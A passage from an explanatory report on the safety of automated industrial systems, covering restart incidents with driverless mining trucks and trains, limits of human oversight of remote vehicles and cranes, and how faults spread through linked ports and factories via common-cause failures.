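Here f gives the vehicle's next state in that mode. A truck with no brakes or steering, 20 m from a wall, hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside S because no command can keep it from hitting the wall.

A yard vehicle meets the condition easily. At 20 km/h, braking at 2 m/s², it stops in under three seconds and about 8 m. Engineers can fit spring-applied brakes, which engage when the power fails and hold the vehicle in place with everything switched off. Other vehicles in the yard are slow too, and the site controller can route them around it.

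A highway truck can't control what comes up behind it, so after a fault it has to keep driving until it is out of traffic.

A chemical reactor has no equivalent of standing still, because the reaction carries on after the controls stop. If m is the mass of the contents and c is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, the temperature T changes at the rate

dT/dt = (heat released − heat removed) / (m · c)

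Suppose a reaction in 10 tonnes of liquid is releasing 500 kW of heat when the cooling pump fails. If the liquid's specific heat is 2 kJ per kilogram per degree, its temperature starts to rise by 1.5°C a minute. If the reaction rate doubles with every 10°C rise, the first 10 degrees take nearly five minutes, the next 10 take 2.4 minutes and the 10 after that take 1.2. Closing the feed valves helps, but whatever is already in the vessel keeps reacting.

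| Machine | Safe state | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Yard vehicle | Standing still with the brakes on and other vehicles kept away | Brakes, and the site controller or a person to redirect traffic |
| Highway truck | Stopped clear of the traffic lanes with warning lights on | Steering, brakes, enough sensing and computing to find a place to stop, and power for the lights |
| Ore train | Stopped with the brakes held on and other trains kept off its track | Brakes and signalling |
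| Reactor | Feeds closed, reaction ended, contents cool and at low pressure | Cooling, often stirring, temperature and pressure readings, and a route for venting gas |

Zheng and colleagues find that designers mostly deal with internal faults by detecting them and switching to a prepared fallback. That works only if the fallback is still possible when the fault appears. A truck that loses its main computer halfway across a long bridge with no shoulder has nowhere safe to stop. Before the truck drives onto the bridge, its planner should check that the backup equipment could take it to the far side.

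The machine also has to stay in its safe state. *BHP train incident caused by multiple factors* describes a loaded ore train in the Pilbara whose driver stopped and got out to inspect a wagon. The train moved off with nobody aboard and travelled 92 km before BHP deliberately derailed it. This was an ordinary train with a driver, so runaways can happen without automation.

### Report 286

WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) gives the clearest account of a dangerous restart. A trailer that provided wireless coverage for a driverless haulage system failed, reducing the network's coverage. Two driverless trucks stopped, as the system's rules for lost communications required, and two operators went out to recover them manually.

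The two driverless trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles near them had lost contact, and the system had projected a safety bubble, a zone that driverless trucks must stay out of, around those vehicles. Staff believed that every vehicle in the area, with or without a driver, had lost communications. That would have meant that none of the driverless trucks could restart by itself, and somebody gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles nearby.

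The trucks were in exception mode, which held them only while the cause of the stop remained. As the operators moved to board, somebody deactivated the last vehicle that had lost communications, which removed its safety bubble. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into one truck's cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

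A simplified version of the trucks' rule shows what went wrong:

truck may move = it has an order AND it has a radio link AND no safety bubble blocks it

Only the safety bubble was holding the trucks, but staff thought the trucks had no radio link. Deactivating the other vehicles removed the bubble. The trucks still had their old orders, so they needed no start command to move. A fourth condition, that a person has released the truck since it last stopped, would have kept both trucks still.

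WorkSafe WA gives three direct causes. The operators tried to board trucks they did not control, they didn't recognise that the trucks were in exception mode, and deactivating the light vehicles let the trucks resume. It also lists contributory causes. Staff did not clearly understand what the trucks would do in each mode, and they could override functions designed as critical safety controls. The communications network had little backup. The operators did not observe the lights showing each truck's mode, and earlier communications faults may have made them less wary. The trucks did not detect that a person was about to board.

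The regulator told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It said mines should base boarding procedures on the manufacturer's recommendations, train and assess staff, and check that they do the task as trained. Mines should also assess the risk before letting anyone override a safety control, and make their networks robust. Finally, the regulator recommended that mines consider moving stopped trucks by remote driving or in a "follow me" mode. This is probably the most valuable recommendation, because nobody would then have to walk up to a truck whose mode is in doubt.

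### The excavator at Goonyella

A driverless truck at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland moved when its communications came back. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that the mine lost communications while the Caterpillar truck was in position near a crewed excavator. The excavator's operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. Communications returned as the operator was on the way back, and the truck, still in autonomous mode, reversed towards the excavator. The operator couldn't move the boom out of the way in time, and the truck damaged one of the excavator's hydraulic cylinders. Nobody was hurt.

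In both incidents, the trucks had unfinished orders and started again once the reason for stopping was gone. At the Western Australian mine, people removed that reason by accident while trying to make the area safe. At Goonyella, the truck restarted because the network recovered, so a rule against deactivating other vehicles would not have helped. Requiring a person to release the truck would have covered both cases.

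Queensland's mines inspectorate advised senior managers to review their procedures for starting up after communications outages. Its chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. He may be right if the truck was designed to resume by itself, but the design could still be a bad one. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union called the incident a failure of safety systems and argued that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground in the area.

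### The AutoHaul collision of 13 May 2024

Signalling normally keeps driverless trains on Rio Tinto's Pilbara railway off occupied track. Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, a train ran into a loaded ore train that had broken down about 80 km from Karratha. Nobody was injured, but published accounts differ on which train did the damage and how close people were to the collision.

In a first statement quoted in *Autonomous train derailment under investigation* (MacNamara, 2024), the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) said it had received a report that a mechanical failure had disabled an ore train, which was then hit by the recovery train going to collect it. The regulator was looking at how the signalling operated and whether people had followed it.

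Rio Tinto said instead that an autonomous train had hit a set of stationary wagons. It said the collision affected 22 wagons and three locomotives, and that nobody was nearby.

*A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024), by the Mining and Energy Union, gives the workers' account. At 8:05 on the evening before the collision, a driverless train with 240 loaded wagons split behind the eighteenth wagon as it came over a peak in the track. Drivers took the front part away. A crew then waited at the northern end of the other 222 wagons for relief locomotives, which needed a special permission called an on-site override before they could approach. At about ten past midnight, a mayday call over the radio warned of a possible collision. Two workers got off the disabled train, and four others were already on the ground within metres of it. At about 12:23, a second driverless train hit the wagons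 from the south, and its three locomotives derailed.

The union believes that controllers mistakenly sent the override to this second train, which had no driver. A recovery locomotive has to approach a train that normal signalling would keep it away from, so the procedure relies on a driver to stop short of the people working there. The union says a driver would also have had 30 seconds to respond before the train braked automatically. A supervisor was supposed to check and approve each override, and the union says nobody should have been able to send one to a train in autonomous mode.

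The crew could describe the second train first-hand, but they couldn't see what a controller in Perth had sent, so the claim about the override is an inference. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reports that Rio Tinto suspended the on-site override. The union took that as tacit confirmation, though a company might equally suspend a procedure as a precaution while it investigates. Rio Tinto rejected the union's claims and said it was confident that its signalling, AutoHaul and operating procedures were safe. The Trains article also mixes up two of the accounts. It reports that the misdirected override led a recovery train to hit the disabled one, which is not what the union said.

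The dispute over who was nearby may be partly about distance. A full train is about 2.4 km long, so 222 wagons would be roughly 2.2 km long, and the crew was at the opposite end from the impact. Rio Tinto could have meant that nobody was near the collision. But the workers were on or beside the train that was hit, and the union points out that a train can part anywhere along its length. If the coupling had broken near the back, the crew would have been near the break. The union counted five workers in its first statement, *Workers lucky to be alive* (2024), and six in its later one.

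The union's timings leave about 13 minutes between the mayday call and the collision. A loaded train travelling at 70 km/h and slowing at 0.1 m/s² stops in a little over three minutes. If the times are right and the mayday was about this train, somebody knew of the danger long before the train had to start braking. None of the published accounts explains why the train didn't stop.

The rail regulator, ONRSR, does not appear to have published an outcome. *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* (Australia's Mining Monthly, July 2024) reported that ONRSR was still following up the collision, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates accidents but does not enforce the law, was not. ONRSR's 2024–25 annual report lists no AutoHaul result among its key investigations and charges. The regulator had 33 investigations under way at the end of June 2025, which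 may include this one.

### The Fortescue collision

In 2019 a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine reversed slowly into another that was parked. AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG* reports that the back corner of the moving truck smashed into the parked truck's cab. The cab was empty and nobody was hurt. Press reports suggested that the wi-fi link between the truck and the control centre had dropped out.

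Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said that the collision was not caused by any failure of the autonomous haulage system. She added that the company's driverless trucks had travelled more than 24.7 million km safely since 2012, as *Not so autonomous* reports. Her denial could be true even if the radio network failed, provided the network counts as a separate service. But the trucks get their instructions over that network, so a safety assessment has to include it. The wi-fi explanation is unconfirmed, and somebody may have made a mistake parking or directing the trucks. The distance record doesn't settle the matter either, since nearly all of those kilometres were presumably normal driving.

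Fortescue said it would investigate and share what it learned. The state's mines department planned to review the company's report before deciding whether to do more.

### From fault to movement

These incidents share much of the same sequence: a fault, a stop, people entering the area, confusion about a machine's mode, and then movement.

| Incident | Fault | Stop | People nearby | Confusion about mode | Movement |
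|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 286 | Communications trailer failed | Two trucks stopped for a safety bubble | Two operators went to board | Staff thought the trucks had lost communications | Both trucks drove forward |
| Goonyella | Communications failed | Truck stood near an excavator | Excavator operator left the cab | Truck was still in autonomous mode | Truck reversed when communications returned |
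| AutoHaul, according to the union | Train split in two | 222 wagons stood on the line | Six workers came to recover them | Override meant for a train with a driver went to one without | A second train hit the wagons |
| Christmas Creek | Possible wi-fi dropout | One truck was parked | Nobody | Unknown | Another truck reversed into it |

Christmas Creek matches the sequence only loosely, and too little is public about its cause to say more. In the AutoHaul case, the train that moved had not broken down. A recovery crew therefore needs protection from working machines as well as the one it came to fix.

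Even rare misunderstandings about a vehicle's mode add up when staff recover vehicles often. Suppose a site has 100 driverless vehicles and each needs a person to recover it once a week. Staff would approach vehicles 5,200 times a year, and if they misread the mode one time in 1,000, they would make that mistake about five times a year. A network fault that stops 30 vehicles at once adds 30 approaches in a single shift, when staff are under pressure to clear the vehicles quickly.

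People restart machines dangerously too. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Mobile Plant Reversing into Light Vehicle* (2022) describes a worker who parked a light vehicle close behind an unoccupied excavator while its operator was working on the ground nearby. The operator climbed back in, restarted the excavator and reversed into the vehicle, which was empty. The worker who parked there could at least infer from the empty cab that the excavator was unlikely to move just then. People near a driverless truck can't make that inference, because its cab is always empty.

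### Keeping a stopped machine still

The most dependable safeguard is physical isolation, which means cutting off the energy that could move the machine. On a yard vehicle, a technician might open a switch between the battery and the motors, lock it open with a personal padlock and keep the key. Neither a controller nor a software fault can then start the motors. On a slope, the technician also needs to chock the wheels, because gravity can still move the vehicle. The technician must be able to reach the switch without standing in the vehicle's path, or the software has to hold the vehicle still until the switch is open.

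At a reactor, cutting the power may also stop the cooling pump, so technicians have to isolate only the part they are working on and keep the cooling running.

Status lights show a machine's mode from a distance. They should distinguish a truck that is waiting for the road to clear from one that a person has locked out, since both stand still. The trucks in Report 286 had mode lights, but the operators did not observe them. It would be better to require a positive signal before anyone approaches, such as a light that comes on only after the truck has confirmed that it will reject orders to move, so that people stay away if the light fails.

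Positive identification guards against sending the right command to the wrong machine. When 12 identical trucks have stopped in a row, "the truck by the crane" could mean any of several. The technician can press a button on the truck, and the control room can check that the same truck's number appears on its screen before changing anything. A second person looking at the same screen is a weaker check, because both people can make the same mistake. On a railway, the train's onboard computer could reject an on-site override unless a driver had logged on in the cab. If the union is right about the AutoHaul collision, that check would have blocked the override.

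The last safeguard is a deliberate restart. The machine cancels its old orders when it stops and stays stopped after the fault clears. Someone checks that the area is empty and each technician removes their own padlock before the control room issues a new order based on fresh readings. A highway accident in Tucson, Arizona, shows the danger of acting on old orders after a restart. Tank Transport's *Feds reviewing autonomous truck mishap* cites industry reports that a person in the cab of a TuSimple truck engaged the driving system without properly rebooting it. The truck carried out an outdated command and veered sharply left.

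These steps take time, and traffic would hardly move if a person had to release every vehicle after every brief hold. A reasonable compromise is to let a vehicle resume by itself after a routine wait for traffic, but require a deliberate restart after a communications fault or whenever anybody has entered the area. The software can enforce this only if it receives a signal when somebody enters, so the entrances need gates or sign-in points connected to the controller.

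Interlocks need the same attention during recovery. On 2 April 2025, a driverless metro train left Chatswood station in Sydney with a door open and reached 99 km/h before it stopped in a tunnel. ONRSR examined the interlock between the doors and the motors, the procedure for isolating a faulty door, and communication between staff.

### What manual working needs

If the automatic system stays down, a site may try to operate manually. The derailment at Wallan, Australia, on 20 February 2020 shows that this can be dangerous even on a railway with a driver in every cab. ONRSR's *Annual Report 2023-24* traces the derailment to a truck that hit an overhead cable on 3 February and started a fire in a signalling equipment room. The signals nearby changed to red, as they should after a fault. Controllers then had to talk each driver through the section at reduced speed, and delays grew.

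The track manager, ARTC, improvised by putting a signaller on the ground and having an extra worker ride with each driver to explain the changed conditions. After one driver refused to pass a red signal on verbal instructions alone and waited more than two hours, ARTC switched the signals off. It also dropped the usual requirement for drivers to repeat instructions back. The extra worker now had to advise drivers on speed without the authority or knowledge to do it. Nobody had carried out a formal risk assessment of the new system.

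ARTC later diverted trains through a side track at Wallan. It published the change on a web portal that the passenger operator, NSW Trains, could no longer access, and didn't send the notice another way. The driver of a Sydney to Melbourne train didn't know about the change and entered the side track at more than 100 km/h. The train derailed, killing two rail workers. The signals had reached their safe state 17 days earlier, and the deaths resulted from what people did afterwards to keep trains running. ARTC has since agreed to complete a risk assessment, with executive approval, before introducing any arrangement that departs from its rules.

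To run a port manually, staff need equipment that doesn't depend on the failed system. A driverless truck with no cab can't take a driver, so they need a tractor to tow it or a remote-driving console, preferably on a separate radio network. They also need an up-to-date copy of the container location records. A reactor's operators need valves they can work by hand and backup power for the cooling pumps.

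People are harder to keep in reserve. A terminal with four quay cranes and five vehicles per crane needs 20 drivers on shift to take over from the software. If it has kept only four, and each trip takes ten minutes, they can serve one crane at no more than 24 lifts an hour. With so few drivers, the terminal can realistically aim only to clear blocked lanes and move urgent cargo.

Those drivers also have to stay in practice. The Mining and Energy Union says Rio Tinto's rail workers are deeply concerned that AutoHaul makes it harder for train drivers to keep up their required competency. The same problem is likely at any plant where software has moved the valves for years, because newer operators will rarely have done it themselves. Regular drills would help, ideally with the automatic system switched off for part of a quiet shift. A shortage of practised staff is more dangerous at a reactor,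 where operators may have only a few minutes to act, than at a port, which can leave its vehicles standing until the system is repaired and lose only time and money.

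## Can people supervise these systems and work beside them?

The staff who restore a site after a failure usually spend the rest of their shift supervising it. Companies call this human oversight, a phrase that covers four jobs: approving actions before software carries them out, answering requests from machines that can't continue, watching for faults, and stopping the site.

| Job | Information needed | Time needed | Authority needed |
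|---|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | The proposed action, the alternatives and the likely result | As long as the action can wait | To refuse, even if work slows down |
| Answering requests | The question and a current view of the machine's surroundings | Seconds to minutes, with the machine stopped or moving slowly | To choose an answer, reject every option or send somebody to the machine |
| Watching for faults | Readings that don't all come from the controller, and knowledge of what is normal | Constant attention | To order a check or slow the machines down |
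| Stopping the site | A sign of danger, and knowledge of what each machine does when it stops | Seconds | To stop everything without asking first |

Having a person approve each action works only when actions are infrequent. The column at Yokkaichi needed adjusting only a few times an hour, so operators had time to consider the software's advice. A terminal with 100 vehicles on ten-minute trips assigns 600 jobs an hour, so a single dispatcher would have six seconds for each. Most dispatchers would probably accept whatever the software suggested.

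Formal authority to stop the software may not be enough either. Several Yokkaichi operators had it but still phoned a colleague to ask whether they could use it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the work they are least prepared for. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators then face the rare, hard cases without the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

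Her main example is a process plant. An experienced operator moves the plant to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. When the operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual.

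Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm may have to act before they have that understanding.

Watching for faults is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, for example, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further, and the level looks normal until the valve is fully open.

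Bainbridge recommends automatic alarms, backed if necessary by alarms that check the alarms. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where a process can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic. She says engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in.

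The argument is convincing, but Bainbridge doesn't measure how quickly skills fade at an automated site. A manager deciding whether to hold drills monthly or yearly would need that figure.

### Answering a vehicle's request

A remote operator who takes calls from many vehicles gets more practice than somebody watching a quiet plant, though mostly on easy cases. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how well people handle simultaneous calls by asking 23 people with no experience of remote control to guide simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks. Between one and four vehicles requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through.

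Participants drew a path with the mouse, placed points for the vehicle to follow, or picked a path that the software suggested. With all three methods, more requests meant more missed vehicles and longer waits. Average workload, which participants rated on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four.

Picking a suggested path worked best, with an average workload of 6.1 against 9.7 for drawing one. But this method requires that the vehicle can still find a possible path and lacks only the permission or confidence to take it. If it can't find one, the operator has to use a less effective method. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since people did best when the software had already done most of the work.

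The experiment probably overstates how well remote operation works, because it left out communication delays. The participants were also young novices in sessions of about 80 minutes, so the results can't show what happens to experienced staff over months of night shifts. Colley and colleagues also describe a project in which 15 people monitored 10 automated trucks and dealt with five events. These participants wanted an all-round view and couldn't tell when a truck was ready to drive itself again.

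Remote staff can answer a vehicle's question promptly and still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a driverless taxi belonging to the US company Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent remote staff a question about whether the bus's signals were active. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles passed the bus too, and there was no crash.

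Waymo says its vehicles can reject suggestions from remote staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies about remote assistance and reports that all of them claimed their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The office considers the Austin case a reason to doubt this. The taxi's software had requested help because it couldn't resolve the situation itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the advice it received.

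Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven autonomous vehicle companies, including the truck developer Aurora, disclosed how often remote staff step in. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how often the staff give the vehicles wrong answers.

### Thirty vehicles at once

Suppose a site has 100 vehicles and each needs three minutes of help every five hours. That makes 20 calls an hour, or 60 minutes of work, which fully occupies one operator. But calls don't arrive at even intervals, and that operator would have no spare time to catch up after a busy spell. With two operators, each is busy half the time. If calls arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait is then about a minute, according to queueing theory.

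Now suppose a radio fault stops 30 vehicles at once. The time needed to clear them is roughly

time = N · s / (c − a)

where N is the number of stopped vehicles, s is the minutes of help each needs, c is the number of operators, and a is the number of operators that routine calls keep busy. Here that is 30 × 3 / (2 − 1), or 90 minutes. It falls to about 80 if stopped vehicles make no routine calls while they wait.

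| Operators on duty | Share of time spent on routine calls | Time to clear 30 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90 minutes |
| 3 | 33% | 45 minutes |
| 4 | 25% | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 10% | 10 minutes |

Ten operators would clear the backlog quickly, but on an ordinary day each would work for only six minutes an hour. They would be bored and short of practice, as Bainbridge predicted.

More reliable vehicles can make the backlog worse. If each vehicle needs help only every ten hours, one operator can handle the routine calls and still be free half the time. A manager might then cut the second post, unless a labour contract required it, and the remaining operator would need three hours to clear the backlog from the same radio fault.

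Even these times are probably optimistic. They are calculated as if every request still took three minutes under pressure, but Colley and colleagues found that people missed more requests when several arrived at once.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. A sudden spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and returned the vehicles to their depots in waves.

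Some stopped taxis were also blocking others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that staff may have to free certain vehicles before others, which is difficult if the system treats each one separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

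In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). This is close to the one-to-50 ratio in the example. Whether it is enough depends on how often vehicles request help and how many can stop at the same time.

Since the power cut, Waymo has been giving its vehicles more information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests in the next power cut, but not necessarily in a flood or a radio failure. A port could also save a lot of time by letting an operator send one answer to 30 vehicles at once, but a mistake like the one in Austin would reach all 30. Sending a single answer would also be the wrong way to restart vehicles if anyone might have entered the area.

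### From the crane cab to an office

Remote work takes people away from dangerous places, a clear advantage that Bainbridge's argument doesn't address. Crane drivers in Hamburg traditionally sit in a cab about 50 metres up, according to *Kleines Lexikon der Hafenberufe und Hafengeschichte* (2018), a short guide to the port's trades.

At its Altenwerder terminal in Hamburg, the operator HHLA is moving this work to an office building. HHLA's *Innovative leap in the Port of Hamburg* (2026) announced that the first three remotely controlled quay cranes would join regular operations in February 2026 and that similar cranes would replace all 14 at the terminal by 2030. About 70 crane drivers had trained on a simulator. Three more cranes arrived in April, according to Hafen Hamburg's *Three additional remote-controlled container gantry cranes for CTA* (2026).

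Railvolution's *Remote-controlled rail handling at Container Terminal Altenwerder* (2026) reports that the terminal's two remotely controlled rail cranes were in operation by August. One is new, and the other is an older crane that people can still drive from its cab. Keeping the cab is a sensible precaution, because drivers can practise there and use it if the remote link fails.

A remote operator may also get a better view, because cameras can show the container's corners up close, while a driver in the cab looks down from 50 metres up. But remote staff can't hear the machine or feel it vibrate, just as the mine supervisors couldn't feel a rough road.

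Interface designers may be able to restore some of that feeling. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), participants monitored automated ground vehicles and aircraft for hazards. They rated their own awareness higher when they had cues they could feel, with or without visual ones, than when they had visual cues alone, and the added cues didn't increase their workload. However, people who feel more aware don't necessarily spot more faults.

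Remote crane operators stay in practice when they handle one lift after another, but they get less practice if software takes over most of the lifts and each operator looks after several cranes. HHLA's new cranes at its Altenwerder terminal have automated loading and unloading, but the company's announcement doesn't give the number of cranes per operator or any injury figures. Altenwerder shows that crane drivers can work from an office, but without injury figures it isn't yet clear how much safer the terminal has become. Some people still work close to the cranes, including the lashers, who secure containers on ships.

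### Certifying a control centre

When a machine depends on a control room, assessors have to examine the room as well. In shipping, these rooms are remote operation centres, offices on shore where people monitor automated ships and sometimes control them. Assessors usually treat a centre as part of each ship it serves, so they may repeat much of the same work for each new ship.

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared database of hazards, their causes and ways to reduce them. Assessors would add what they learned from each centre in a general form, and the next team would start from those entries. The paper's example is an automated ship that enters a harbour and needs an operator's help to dock.

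The database would group hazards by source:

- the data link between ship and shore
- the operator's screens and controls
- the operator, who may misread information or lack a skill
- weaknesses in the design that cause trouble even when nothing has broken, such as a screen that shows old data without an adequate warning

An operator may instruct a whole fleet, adjust one ship's route, steer a ship directly or only monitor it, and each role has different hazards. Neurohr and colleagues compared 15 methods of finding these hazards. They suggest using either one broad method, such as Leveson's procedure, which is based on her account of accidents, or a technical method paired with one designed for human error.

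So far this is only a concept, and the next step is to analyse a real centre. The model behind the database has one workstation and one ship, so it doesn't yet cover the problem in San Francisco, where many vehicles needed help at the same time. Reusing entries should save time, but assessors would still have to check that each one fits the new centre.

### On foot among driverless vehicles

Some port workers have to cross vehicle lanes on foot. Che, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports*, used virtual reality to study how people might behave around driverless vehicles there. The 33 participants, 25 men and eight women aged 20 to 28, wore headsets and used handheld controllers to cross a 10-metre-wide road between stacks of containers. Eleven driverless vehicles drove past in a line, with gaps of 3 to 8 seconds.

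Each participant crossed in eight scenarios, which differed in weather, time of day, vehicle size and whether containers blocked the view. In half of the scenarios, participants had a 40-second deadline with a countdown. The researchers recorded the gap each person accepted, the waiting time, the crossing time and the post-encroachment time, which is the time between the pedestrian clearing the vehicle's path and the vehicle arriving there. Participants also rated the risk.

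The last column of the table gives the effect size, the share of the variation in each measure that the condition accounts for by itself.

| Condition | Effect | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | People accepted smaller gaps | 10.7% |
| Large vehicles | People accepted larger gaps | 8.4% |
| Night | People accepted larger gaps | 3.7% |
| Containers blocking the view | People waited longer | 4.3% |
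| Containers blocking the view | Post-encroachment time was shorter | 2.1% |

All five effects remained statistically significant in a fuller model that allowed for differences between participants, although the last was only just significant. Night accounted for 31% of the variation in one of the risk ratings, so people felt much less safe in the dark, but they changed their behaviour only a little.

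The most worrying result is that when containers blocked their view, people waited longer but still cleared the vehicle's path with less time to spare. Che and colleagues also write that the deadline shortened this margin, called post-encroachment time, but the effect was not significant in their model (p = 0.335).

None of the participants worked at a port, though 24 had a background in shipping or transport. The participants knew the vehicles couldn't hurt them, and they moved with a controller instead of walking. The study tested only eight of the 48 possible combinations of conditions, so it can't reliably show whether a deadline is more dangerous when containers block the view.

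The distance at which the virtual vehicles detected pedestrians was also an assumption. They began braking 5 to 9 metres away, depending on the light and weather, because people could read a printed chart at those distances. Vehicles with lidar might detect a person from farther away. A yard vehicle travelling at 20 km/h needs about 8 metres to stop, so it should travel more slowly if it can detect people only 5 metres ahead.

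Che and colleagues recommend cameras at blind corners, devices that report each worker's position, and schedules with enough slack that nobody has to hurry. They consider separate walkways and barriers the most effective safeguard. That seems right even without the experiment, because a worker behind a barrier doesn't have to judge a gap.

### How many machines can one person oversee?

People can reliably approve actions that come up a few times an hour and can wait, such as opening a new intersection or changing a reactor's recipe, but they can't usefully approve every job in a yard of 100 vehicles.

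One operator seems able to answer requests from a few dozen vehicles on an ordinary day, if each vehicle can wait safely, though no published error rate confirms this. The site should size its team for the largest number of vehicles that one fault can stop and for how long they can block the lanes. It could train staff from other jobs to help in an emergency instead of keeping ten people almost idle.

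People shouldn't be the main safeguard against hidden faults, even on a single machine, because their attention fades within about half an hour. Automatic alarms should detect these faults, using separate sensors where possible, and people should investigate each alarm.

One person can stop every vehicle in a yard with one button, whether there are five or 500. The button should be within reach of the people working in the yard as well as the control room, since they may be the first to notice danger. A reactor's operators can't shut everything off this way, because the cooling has to stay on.

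## How does a fault or an attack spread across linked sites?

Stopping a terminal may make its yard safe, but the trucks, warehouses and factories that depend on it carry on until they run out of goods or storage space. How far the stoppage spreads depends largely on how much stock, storage space and time there is between one site and the next.

### From the terminal to the factory

Suppose a factory uses one container of raw material an hour. Trucks take four hours to bring each container from the port to a warehouse, which holds 60. Another 12 are in the factory's yard. Then the software at the port terminal fails, and the terminal's gates stay shut for 60 hours.

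Hauliers notice at once because their drivers are queuing at a closed gate. Trucks already on the road keep reaching the warehouse for another four hours. The first truck after the restart also takes four hours, so the warehouse goes 60 hours without a delivery. The factory has 72 hours of stock, so it keeps running with 12 hours to spare.

Reopening the gates doesn't end the trouble, because every other customer is waiting too. If this factory's containers are a day back in the queue, the gap grows to 84 hours and production stops for 12. The number of days a terminal needs to clear its backlog is

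time = B / (c − a)

where B is the number of containers waiting, c is the number it can handle in a day and a is the number of new ones arriving each day. A terminal that normally handles 1,000 a day has 2,500 waiting after 60 hours. If it can manage 1,250 a day at full stretch, it catches up in ten days. If it can manage only 1,050, it takes 50.

Empty space in the yard gives ships time in the same way. A yard with 10,000 slots that is 85% full has room for 1,500 more containers. If ships unload 1,000 more containers a day than they load, the yard fills in 36 hours. A yard that starts 95% full fills in 12 hours. Factories that export face the same problem, because finished goods pile up when the port can't accept them.

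These reserves look like waste on an ordinary day, and cutting them is an obvious way to save money. Suppose the factory's owner cuts the warehouse stock from 60 containers to 12. If each container's contents are worth $40,000 and tying up that money costs 10% a year, the owner saves $192,000 a year. But the same 60-hour stoppage now leaves the factory idle for 36 hours, which costs $720,000 at $20,000 an hour. The cut therefore saves money only if such stoppages happen less often than about once every four years. An optimiser working from two years of records with no stoppages would count the saving and leave out the loss. A human planner could easily do the same, though one who remembered the last closure might keep some stock in reserve.

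### One cause, several failures

Stock protects a factory from one late delivery better than from a fault that stops the port, the railway and the warehouse together. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several machines or safeguards at once, as the faulty pressure sensor did in the earlier reactor example.

Suppose a yard has two safeguards against a collision, and each fails once in every 1,000 times that the yard needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables the other as well. Engineers call this share β. If p is the chance that one safeguard fails, the chance that both fail is

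βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. The second is negligible, at slightly under one in a million. A small shared cause therefore makes a double failure about 50 times as likely. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind wouldn't help much if the shared cause disables that one too, but halving β would nearly halve the risk.

The table applies this to things that driverless vehicles and linked sites often share.

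| Shared item | What one failure could do | A more independent safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Send every vehicle into a lane that is closed | A physical barrier, or sensors that detect people and obstacles without using the map |
| Software update | Put the same bug in the whole fleet overnight | Updating a few vehicles first and keeping the old version ready |
| Positioning signal | Give many vehicles a wrong position, or none | Markers in the ground, or laser measurements of nearby structures |
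| Wireless network | Stop the vehicles and cut remote operators off from them | A second network with its own power supply |
| Supplier | Leave several ports without repairs or support for the same product | Manual procedures that staff have practised, or a second supplier |

A wireless network failure can be hard to recover from because the people who would help the stopped vehicles may need the same network to reach them. Felixstowe's driverless trucks, for example, share one private 5G network. Adding vehicles from a second maker would give little protection against a radio failure if they used that network too.

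β is hard to estimate. Double failures are so rare that a site may run for years without recording one, so engineers have to rely on judgement and on records from other sites. Finding and removing shared parts is usually easier than proving that β is 1% instead of 5%.

### Three cyber incidents at ports

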